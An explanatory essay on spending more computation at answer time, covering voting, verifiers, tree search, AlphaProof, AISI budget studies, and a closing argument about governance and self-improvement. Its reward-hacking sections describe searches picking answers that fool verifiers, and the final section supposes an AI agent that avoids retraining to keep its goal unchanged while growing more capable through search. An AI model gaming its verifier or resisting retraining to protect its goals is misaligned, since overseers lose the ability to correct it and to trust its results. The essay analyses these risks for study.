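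## Language models: more computation from the same weights

A language model is a policy over text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far. A program can take a single answer from the model, or it can use more computation on the same question, mainly in four ways.

| Method | What the extra computation does | What needs training |
|---|---|---|
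| Longer chain of reasoning | The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and may check or revise them | Nothing for a short chain, the model itself for a long one |
| Many samples with a vote | The model answers many times, and the most common answer wins | Nothing |
| Many samples with a verifier | The model answers many times, and a verifier picks one answer | Nothing if a program can check answers, otherwise a second network |
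| Tree search over partial answers | A program extends several unfinished answers and drops the weaker ones | Usually a second network that scores unfinished answers |

The last three methods can use an ordinary model unchanged, but long reasoning requires further training. A prompt can get an ordinary model to write out a few steps, which already helps, but OpenAI's o1 and its successors learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Brown's 2026 slides show that in a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, accuracy and answer length rose together during training. According to the slides, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's gold-medal model for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for hours. Comparing o1 with an ordinary model therefore measures the combined effect of extra thinking and extra training. Measuring the effect of thinking alone requires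 varying how much computation a single trained model uses to answer.

Models also needed training to revise their answers well, at least in 2024. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) report that asking models to correct their own reasoning was largely ineffective, so they trained a model to do it. The trained model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the starting model and the task. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning would have added almost nothing to a model as weak as GPT-2, and that it helps little with pure recall, such as a person's date of birth.

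### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, independently on each attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. But on average only two of the hundred answers are correct, so someone who cannot tell which ones are correct and picks at random is still right 2% of the time.

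A vote helps only if the correct answer gets more votes than any wrong one. Two matching correct answers are enough to win if the wrong attempts all give different answers, but if the model makes the same mistake 10% of the time, that mistake gets about ten votes in 100 attempts and nearly always wins.

Now suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts each wrong one with probability f, and the program picks at random among the accepted answers. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is

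p/a · [1 − (1 − a)^k], with a = p + (1 − p)f.

| Chance that a wrong answer passes (f) | Success with 100 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

The number of attempts affects only the part in brackets, which soon approaches 1. The fraction p/a depends on the verifier, and more sampling doesn't raise it. A verifier that accepts one in twenty bad answers removes about two thirds of the gain.

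Real benchmarks contain questions of very different difficulty. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, a study led by Bradley Brown, not Noam Brown, took up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If C of N samples for a problem are correct, they estimate its coverage at k attempts as

1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k),

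the chance that k samples drawn from the N include a correct one. With 2 correct samples out of 10, for example, three draws succeed 53% of the time.

The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The model's successes must therefore come from a small group of problems, and its chance on most of the others is close to zero. The Pythia models solved none of the problems in the set, even with 10,000 attempts.

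In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, François Chaubard argued to Noam Brown that a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow way of sorting a list, would never reach the faster merge sort by thinking longer. Brown agreed for a model that had seen nothing else, but replied that if the model has any chance of producing merge sort, somebody can time it and notice that it is faster. Brown calls this difference between finding an answer and checking one the generator-verifier gap. Sampling needs both a nonzero chance of producing the answer and a check that takes little computation.

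### Voting levels off early

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of voting in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They tested three sizes of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, on MATH, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled multiple solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and chose the answer with the largest group.

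| Minerva's parameters | One answer | Vote | Samples in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 |
| 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 |
| 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 |

The vote raised the largest model's score by half, with no change to its weights. The table also gives something like a training-equivalent factor. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter model scored higher than a model 8.6 times larger that answered once, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than one about seven times larger. The first comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because the largest Minerva model had much less extra training on mathematics than the other two. The smaller model also used about 30 times as much computation per question in that comparison, because it generated 256 answers and the larger model generated one.

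Adding more samples to a vote soon brings little improvement. On MATH, voting with 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy it reached with many more. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that voting estimates which answer the model gives most often. More samples make that estimate more precise, but they don't help if the most common answer is wrong.

The model often generated a correct answer that the vote did not select. At least one of 256 samples from the 62-billion-parameter model was correct on 84.5% of problems, about twice the vote's score. Some of those samples reached the right number through bad reasoning. After correcting for this, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate the figure at above 68%, so the vote missed valid solutions to at least about a quarter of the problems.

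Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found an even wider gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried choosing answers by majority voting, with a *reward model* (a network trained to score answers) and with a combination of the two, but the best improvement from the same hundredfold increase in samples was from 40.5% to 41.4%. On a set of easier problems, they read 105 of the model's correct solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90%. The correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect.

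### Tree search with a learned verifier

Snell and colleagues tried using the verifier while the model was still writing. They trained a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. To produce the training data, they had the language model finish many solutions from each step and counted how often it reached the right answer. The score is like a value estimate in Go, but for an unfinished solution instead of a board position.

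They compared three ways to use the scoring model on 500 MATH problems. *Best-of-N* writes N complete solutions and uses their scores to choose a final answer. *Beam search* might write 16 first steps, keep the four with the highest scores, write four continuations of each, and repeat. *Lookahead search* does the same but writes a few steps past each candidate before scoring it, so it resembles a simple version of MCTS.

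Beam search did best with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation. This is nearly the opposite of the result in Go, where looking further ahead produced the gain. Part of the reason is that looking three steps ahead takes extra computation, which leaves only a quarter as many solutions to choose from. Snell and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the verifier, because stronger search found solutions that scored well without being right, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two steps.

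A larger beam search made results worse on easy problems but helped consistently on moderately hard ones, because the model rarely solved those correctly without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, but that figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to judge difficulty.

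### How much model size the extra computation replaced

Snell and colleagues then set their model against one with about 14 times as many parameters, at equal total computation. Training a model with N parameters on D₁ tokens takes about 6ND₁ operations, and generating D₂ tokens takes about 2ND₂. A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. If the small model spends the difference on its answers instead, it can use

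M + 3(M − 1) · D₁/D₂

times as much computation on each one. For M = 14, the allowance depends heavily on how much the model will write in its lifetime.

| Tokens generated per training token (D₂/D₁) | Extra computation allowed per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The less a model is used, the more computation it can spend on each question before a larger model becomes the better use of total computation. The small model with extra computation generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems with light use, but the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems or with heavy use. With the same model and methods, the training-equivalent factor was above 14 for some questions and below 14 for others. In Hex, by contrast, Jones could describe the trade between training and search computation with a single rate.

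The comparison probably favors extra thinking somewhat, because the larger model had no more training data than the small one and answered each question only once. Developers usually get more from a given amount of training computation by increasing both model size and training data.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a much higher ratio. With search guided by a process reward model, a language model with 1 billion parameters scored higher than one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A model with 7 billion parameters beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The factor of 405 comes from models that were both tested, whereas Brown's 100,000 for poker was extrapolated. But the ratio leaves out the reward model's parameters, and the best search strategy depended heavily on the choice of model, reward model and problem difficulty. The result shows how much search can add on school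 mathematics with a well-matched verifier, but it doesn't measure the value of search for language models in general.

### Larger budgets for the models of 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how scores rise with the token budget in newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. When a model's working text grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there. It could submit up to 999 answers. Each model made ten runs at every task, and in half of them it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct.

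| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
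| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains come to about 3.5 and 1.9 points per doubling. Both have a margin of error of ten or eleven points, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so solving one more adds over eight points. The software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely rose even with over 600 times the usual budget. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

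Newer models made better use of large computing budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones continued to improve. A weak model can also level off because it has reached the limit of its ability. In a long simulated cyberattack, the oldest model stopped improving after little progress, and the newest after completing most of the steps.

These curves are closer to coverage than to the score of a system that has to choose one answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a pass-fail task as solved if any submission was correct, even in runs where the model was never told which one was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in those runs, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found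 a correct solution kept it.

Feedback about correctness made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on an answer key, which nobody has for an unsolved question. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget among separate attempts worked best on questions that need no tools and worst on tasks where the model works step by step in a persistent environment.

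### Proofs and code, where a program can check the answer

Formal proof is the language-model task most like a board game. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a proof advances through commands called tactics. Lean applies each tactic, returns what remains to be proved, and reports when nothing remains, so it serves as both an exact simulator and an exact verifier.

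DeepMind built AlphaProof on this basis. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that suggests tactics and estimates how many steps a proof still needs. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's uses both the suggestions and the estimates. Unlike AlphaZero's search, it has to handle tactics that split a goal into several parts, all of which must be proved. It gives such a position the value of its hardest part, much as minimax assumes the opponent's best reply. The network learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements.

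| Computation per problem | Weights | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam (university competition) problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Fixed | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Fixed | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Trained further on each problem | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Trained further on each problem | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With fixed weights, 360 times more search added 10 to 12 percentage points, or about 1.3 per doubling. In the last two rows, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before trying the original again, so the gains do not come from search alone. AlphaProof used this method for all three problems it solved at the 2024 IMO, training for two to three days on each. This makes its part in the silver-medal result poor evidence of how much search adds to fixed weights.

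It is hard to tell how much the changed weights mattered. If search had kept adding points at its earlier rate, 100 times more search would have added eight or nine points, about as much as 50 TPU days of extra training did. But each further increase in search usually adds less, and Hubert and colleagues report that the extra training often solved problems that larger searches could not.

None of these results has a no-search baseline. The table starts at two TPU minutes of search and has no row for the network writing a proof by itself, so AlphaProof has no equivalent of the 2,130-point comparison for AlphaGo Zero. The results do compare search with training. After the full training run, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions of the network did not reach that level with any tested amount of search, even with far more simulations.

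More recent work suggests that language models may not need a separate tree search. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a simple loop. The model edits a proof, receives Lean's error messages, and decides when to submit. If the checker rejects the proof, the model writes a summary of its findings and continues. The loop doesn't prescribe how to divide the problem or which branches to explore. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and one long attempt per problem, it solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems at about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans a set of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them, solved 597 with the same model at about $1.47 each. Its count includes any problem proved in at least one of four runs.

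A weak baseline can make structured search look more valuable than it is. Goedel-Architect's simpler baseline solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample in 32 attempts, while the h1 loop solved 89% of the full set in one attempt. The loop still searches in a broad sense, because the model tries something else when one approach fails, but the model directs this search instead of an outside program.

Moalla and colleagues also varied the budget on 100 formalised research conjectures that people had already settled.

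| Model in the h1 loop | Budget per problem | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Under $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Under $9 | 66 |

Each doubling of the budget added roughly three problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, needed about a third of Gemini's budget for the same 66. However, prices at different companies are only a loose measure of computation. The loop also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. Some successful attempts were very long, including one that ran for 95 hours. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, extending an attempt could cost less than starting again.

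In programming, repeated sampling can be compared with a single attempt. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to fix reported faults in real software, and the share it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. But the researchers used the same tests to choose among the attempts and to grade the fixes, and a programmer facing a new fault may not have such tests.

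Tests can also be wrong. In the same benchmark, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix. In the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution known to be correct. Even Lean checks only the statement it receives, and Moalla and colleagues found that their system sometimes "solved" a conjecture by disproving a faulty translation of it. For instance, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked one of its conditions.

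### When more samples make the choice worse

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the gain from sampling. A verifier that ranks some wrong answers above all the right ones can reverse it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and get a score of 0.9, 79% are plainly wrong and get 0.1, and 1% are wrong in a way that fools the verifier into giving 1.0. Best-of-N then picks a correct answer only if the sample contains at least one and none of the deceptive ones, which has probability

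0.99^N − 0.79^N.

| Samples (N) | Chance of picking a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 15 | 83% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

At first, more samples help because at least one is more likely to be correct. Later, they mostly add chances for the verifier to rate a wrong answer highly, a problem researchers call *reward hacking* or over-optimization. The verifier's scores rise the whole time, so someone watching only those would see steady improvement.

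Random error in the verifier's scores need not cause a decline on its own. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyzes a case in which answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of N answers is then expected to be σM better than average, where M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 1.5 for 10 samples and 2.5 for 100. If the verifier's scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation ρ with quality, the highest-scoring answer is expected to be ρσM better than average. With a poor verifier (ρ = 0.3), this is only 30% of the possible gain, but more samples still help a little.

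Whether accuracy peaks as samples are added therefore depends on whether the highest scores go to excellent answers or to the verifier's worst mistakes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out which will happen. In its experiments, accuracy declines with more samples on some datasets but not on others.

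*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports both outcomes in models that control robots. The robot's model proposed up to 75 actions, and a verifier predicted their results and chose one. The researchers compared a perfect verifier with versions that had deliberate errors, such as over-responsive dynamics, which makes the robot appear to react more strongly than it does.

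| Cases | Number of proposed actions | Tasks completed safely | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, flawed verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Safety around people, over-responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, over-responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |

The researchers picked the last two rows because they show the problem clearly, so such steep declines are not typical. Averaged over all 60 cases, selection with the flawed verifiers still helped, achieving about half of the possible improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Selection can therefore make some tasks more dangerous even when the average improves.

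The remedies resemble those in Stratego and Diplomacy, where search worked better when it stayed close to the original policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimistic selection, which lowers the score of answers the verifier may be overrating, and proves that a suitable penalty beats ordinary best-of-N in its normal-distribution setting. The method in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* raised accuracy on the datasets with reward hacking while drawing far fewer samples. HedgeTune, a 2025 method described in the same paper, sets its parameters separately for each dataset. This requires validation data, so someone must already be able to judge similar answers correctly.

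## The argument from games to open-ended tasks

The results for games and language models support a broader argument about how capable an AI system could become without further training. Different writers have defended different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. In games, search made fixed policies far stronger.
2. The gains came from a general property of computation at the moment of decision.
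3. Open-ended tasks, such as scientific research or running a company, have that property too.
4. A system could therefore become much more capable while its weights, and any goals they encode, stay the same.

The first premise is true of the games its defenders usually cite. Brown's 2026 slides rely on poker and Go, where search helped enormously. Stratego or Atari would have been much weaker evidence.

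### Sutton and Brown on general methods

The best-known defence of the second premise is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It argues that methods which exploit growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way". He recalls that when deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess dismissed it as brute force. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later.

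Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives only limited support to relying on search with fixed weights. Of its four main examples, only chess and Go involve looking ahead, while speech recognition and computer vision improved through statistics and learning. Sutton also compares research strategies over decades, during which developers kept retraining their systems. He does not claim that search alone can keep improving a system that has stopped learning.

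Brown applies the idea to language models. After discussing poker and Go in the slides, he asks whether these models have a general way to use more computation, gives reasoning models as the answer, and closes with a quotation from Sutton. In the Latent Space interview, he also argues that training ever larger models without reasoning would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence.

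Brown also says that the comparison with AlphaGo fails at self-play. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then gained from search, and its successors improved much further through self-play. Language models have followed the first two steps. The third is harder to copy, because self-play works so well in Go by leading towards an equilibrium, as it does in two-player zero-sum games. In mathematics, a model rewarded for setting another model difficult problems might just set 30-digit multiplications.

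The search itself also changed between games and language models. One of the podcast's hosts notes that DeepSeek, the developer of R1, did not find MCTS very useful, and most reasoning models write longer chains of thought instead. So tree search itself cannot be the general property. A more plausible candidate is that an action's consequences are often easier to judge than the action itself, as when a recapture shows that a chess move was bad. Whether that holds in a new task depends on how well the system can predict and judge those consequences.

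### How much training the extra computation replaces

Davidson and colleagues offer the broadest set of measurements. They studied techniques that developers add after a language model's initial training, and estimated how much training computation would produce the same improvement. Most techniques matched the effect of increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than 20-fold. The one-time computation they required was usually below 1% of that used in the original training. However, many of these techniques change the model's weights.

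| Technique | Training-equivalent factor on a favourable benchmark | Computation per answer | Change to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times | None |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | 10 times | None |
| Agent that explores and reviews several lines of work | Over 10 | About 80 times | None |
| 100 answers and a verifier | Over 26 | 200 times | Developers train a separate verifier |
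| Web browsing | Over 13 | Unchanged | Developers train the model further |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 | Unchanged | Developers train the model further |

The largest factor in the table comes from further training and requires no extra computation per answer. It supports the claim that improvements that take little computation remain after initial training, but it is not evidence about search. The techniques that do not change the weights still have substantial factors on tasks that suit them. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to extend this work, reports that its forecasts relied on an ill-defined "average task" and that researchers need experiments to learn how well such techniques combine.

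A coding example reviewed by Davidson and colleagues isolates the effect of more samples, using DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode. A version with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 samples. The larger model took about 100 times as much computation to train. It also used about 30 times as much computation per sample, so the smaller model used only about 33 times as much per problem.

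The research group Epoch AI asks how far such trades can go. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* collects estimates of the largest useful exchange for several methods, given here as multiples:

| Method | Training computation it can replace | Extra computation during use |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checks | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
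| Repeated sampling with expensive checks | 10 times | 28 times |

When answers are easy to check, the useful range of repeated sampling grows from a factor of 28 to a factor of a million. For MCTS, the range shrinks to nothing as a program approaches perfect play, as it did in Hex. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise reports that trading training compute for inference compute works only within a limited range, often a few powers of ten.

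Epoch AI also calculates how a developer should divide computation between training and use to minimise the total across all users. If increasing training computation 10^β-fold reduces computation during use 10^α-fold, training should get α/(α + β) of the total, which is half when α = β = 1. Someone with a single important problem can still use far more computation on one answer than the developer would on a typical one.

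*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides more recent data. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about a tenth as much computation as others needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score the others reached with 111,300. The paper gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The comparison averages the best models at each level of training, so differences in the models' age and design also affect it. In every release period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, though newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened.

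These estimates make a factor of about 10 plausible for many language-model tasks, and 1,000 plausible where a program can check answers with little compute. They don't support a factor of 100,000, Brown's figure for poker and Go, as a general expectation.

### No exact simulator, no final score

A Go program can compute the exact position that follows each move, but a company considering a new product has to predict how customers and competitors will respond, and its errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets every step of a ten-step plan right 60% of the time and every step of a 50-step plan right only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures are 90% and 61%. The weak gains from search in Atari, where MuZero had to learn its simulator, show that prediction errors can matter even in a small environment.

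Brown replies in the Latent Space interview that language models already contain an implicit model of the world, which improves as they grow. A better world model makes deeper planning more useful, but the improvement comes from training, not search. In some tasks, a system can try an action instead of predicting its result. A programming agent, for example, can run its code in a copy of the real environment, read the error and start again.

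Search also needs a way to score outcomes. When a search in Go reaches the end of the game, the rules determine who won, but nobody can score a business strategy or a philosophical essay so exactly. Brown offers Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, as a counterexample. It has no easily checked measure of success, but people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and Brown argues that this is enough for models to improve. In a conversation with François Chaubard published by The Transcript Desk, Brown also said that in 2017 he had been more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. By 2026 he thought existing models could probably do it with suitable supporting software.

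These examples show that developers can train useful systems without an exact score. They are weaker evidence about search, because a search may need thousands of judgements for each decision. People can supply some judgements during training, but during use a learned verifier has to make most of them, and the search may select answers that the verifier wrongly rates highly. The flat scores on HealthBench, which grades answers against medical experts' criteria instead of a simple right answer, are a reason for caution about search on such tasks.

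Results on narrow cybersecurity tasks are more favourable. *More compute, more capability*, a summary of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates the longest tasks, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about two hours to 14 for the best models. Each doubling of the budget therefore extended it by more than half.

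Some of the gain from a larger token budget comes from letting an agent finish its task rather than from choosing better actions. An agent with too small a budget has to stop before it finishes, a limit with no counterpart in chess, where a policy can complete a game with one evaluation per move. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise with the time a human would need, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

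### Too many possible actions

In open-ended tasks, search can consider only the options the policy proposes. A chess program can list its legal moves, typically about 30, but a scientist choosing the next project has no such list, and even a short email can be written in countless ways.

In the conversation with Chaubard, Brown accepts that blind search would be hopeless here, comparing it to a million monkeys at typewriters, who would take a very long time to produce anything useful. A good prior, the knowledge a model gets from its training data, directs the search towards promising ideas. Brown also says that attempts to learn the video game StarCraft without human data worked poorly, and agrees that the number of possible actions was probably the reason.

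In Diplomacy, SearchBot considered only a few of the many possible combinations of orders, and search still made it much stronger. But a search limited to the options its policy favors keeps the policy's blind spots, as the cyclic attack on KataGo showed. If a language model would propose the right idea once in a billion attempts, a search with a thousand attempts will almost certainly miss it. More training can make the idea more likely, and a search can also reach it through smaller steps that are each reasonably likely.

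### Waiting for results and irreversible actions

In the Latent Space interview, Brown names cost and time as limits on test-time computation. A model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. Brown calls this the strongest case for expecting slow progress. His main example is drug research, where finding out whether a drug extends human life takes years, however quickly a model can think.

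Suppose a research cycle consists of a 12-month experiment and one month of analysis. A system that does the analysis instantly shortens the cycle from 13 months to 12, about 8%. It could save more by choosing better experiments or running several at once, but Brown notes that parallel experiments help only to some extent.

According to Brown's slides, a chain of thought is serial because each step depends on the previous ones, so a longer chain takes more time. Parallel methods, such as sampling many answers and taking a vote, return an answer sooner but use computation less efficiently. A system that has to respond within seconds therefore cannot use a large amount of computation as effectively as one that has a week.

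Actions in the world may also be impossible to undo. Brown contrasts a robot that simulates a movement, sees that it would break something and chooses another with a robot that breaks the object and then wants to take the action back. Only the first approach works for real decisions, which rules out many of the gains from repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and causes permanent failure with probability h, the chance of succeeding before failing is at most p/(p + h). With a 2% chance of success and a 1% chance of permanent failure per attempt, an agent allowed unlimited attempts would still succeed only two thirds of the time.

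The third premise is therefore most convincing for software, mathematics and some kinds of hacking, where a system can test its work quickly and recover from mistakes. AISI similarly suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. For long projects in the physical world or in politics, the argument depends on predictions and value estimates whose quality nobody has measured.

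### Safety tests with small budgets

In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that developers report performance as a curve over computation and account for realistic high spending in their safety frameworks. According to the slides, tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear or biological weapons typically use less than $100 of computation, while a state could easily spend $10 million. A model that seems safe in the test might therefore be dangerous to release. This proposal does not require the full argument from games to open-ended tasks.

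Going from $100 to $10 million is a 100,000-fold increase in spending, or about 17 doublings. If AISI's cybersecurity trend continued that far, the length of task a model could complete would grow about 1,800-fold. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from four doublings of data to 17. On HealthBench, the same extra spending might add nothing. How much a low-budget test underestimates a model can therefore vary widely between tasks, which is a good reason to measure how performance changes with spending.

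Measuring it is difficult. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers sometimes get days instead of weeks before a release, and that many share a connection to the model with strict usage limits. More money can't solve the problem of long runs, because, as Brown notes, the only sure way to learn what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but says whether such forecasts are reliable is an open question.

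Expensive tests could also give early warning of capabilities that may soon become much cheaper. Brown suggests that a capability which costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, the same fall would take a little over two years. The estimates differ widely, but under either one governments would have only a short time to prepare.

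### What Ord expects for AI governance

In a report for GovAI, Oxford researcher Toby Ord examines what these trends mean for regulation. Several laws apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^25 in the EU. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more computation per task and performs like one trained with 10^27, yet stays below the legal threshold. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus make such a large jump less likely, and Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a limit that more computation cannot overcome.

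Higher costs per task would also slow the spread of powerful systems. If a model needs 100 times more computation for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The first systems that match human workers might cost more than the workers. Stealing a model's weights would become less valuable to someone who wants to run it widely, because the thief would still have to pay for the computation. Theft could become more valuable to someone who needs only a few answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons.

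Ord became more cautious about some of these effects. In the February 2025 version, published by Forethought, he wrote that more computation during use would make models whose weights anyone can download less important, but in the GovAI version he wrote that it would do so only "somewhat".

### Self-improvement with unchanged weights

The argument's conclusion matters most for an AI agent that tries to become better at achieving its goal. Retraining could make the agent more capable, but training changes the weights in whatever way improves the training score, which may also change the agent's goal. Judged by the agent's present goal, a more capable successor with a different goal could be worse than no successor. Search avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged.

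However, more search can change an agent's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. A policy may have learned caution from human examples, while the value estimate measures only success at the task. A stronger search then follows the estimate more closely and the caution less. With the same weights, Ataraxos lost several hundred rating points when its search no longer stayed close to its own network. What an agent pursues in practice depends on the policy, the value estimate and how strongly the search weighs each.

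The value estimate also limits how much the agent can gain. Let U(a) be the true worth of a plan a by the agent's own goal and V(a) its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than ε. An unlimited search finds the plan with the highest V. Since V can overrate that plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε,

U(chosen plan) ≥ U(best plan) − 2ε.

If an agent scores plans from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.01, the plan it picks is guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the best available. With errors of up to 0.3, the plan is only guaranteed to be within 0.6 of the best, which is almost useless. In Go, a search can reduce the error by looking further ahead, and the error is zero at the end of the game. In an open-ended task, the final outcome may be too far ahead for the agent to predict, so more search would find plans that look better to the agent without making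 its judgement more accurate.

Search also costs money at every decision. If a task costs $1 with ordinary use and $100 with heavy search, a million tasks cost $100 million instead of $1 million. A successor that had learned to give the same answers without search would save $99 on each task.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search in this way, over about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation, and Ord describes how successive language models might do the same. The method could lead to rapid self-improvement, but Ord stresses that it may not work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the necessary data now costs less to produce, though published figures don't show whether any company has used such data to train a model that then produces data for the next one.

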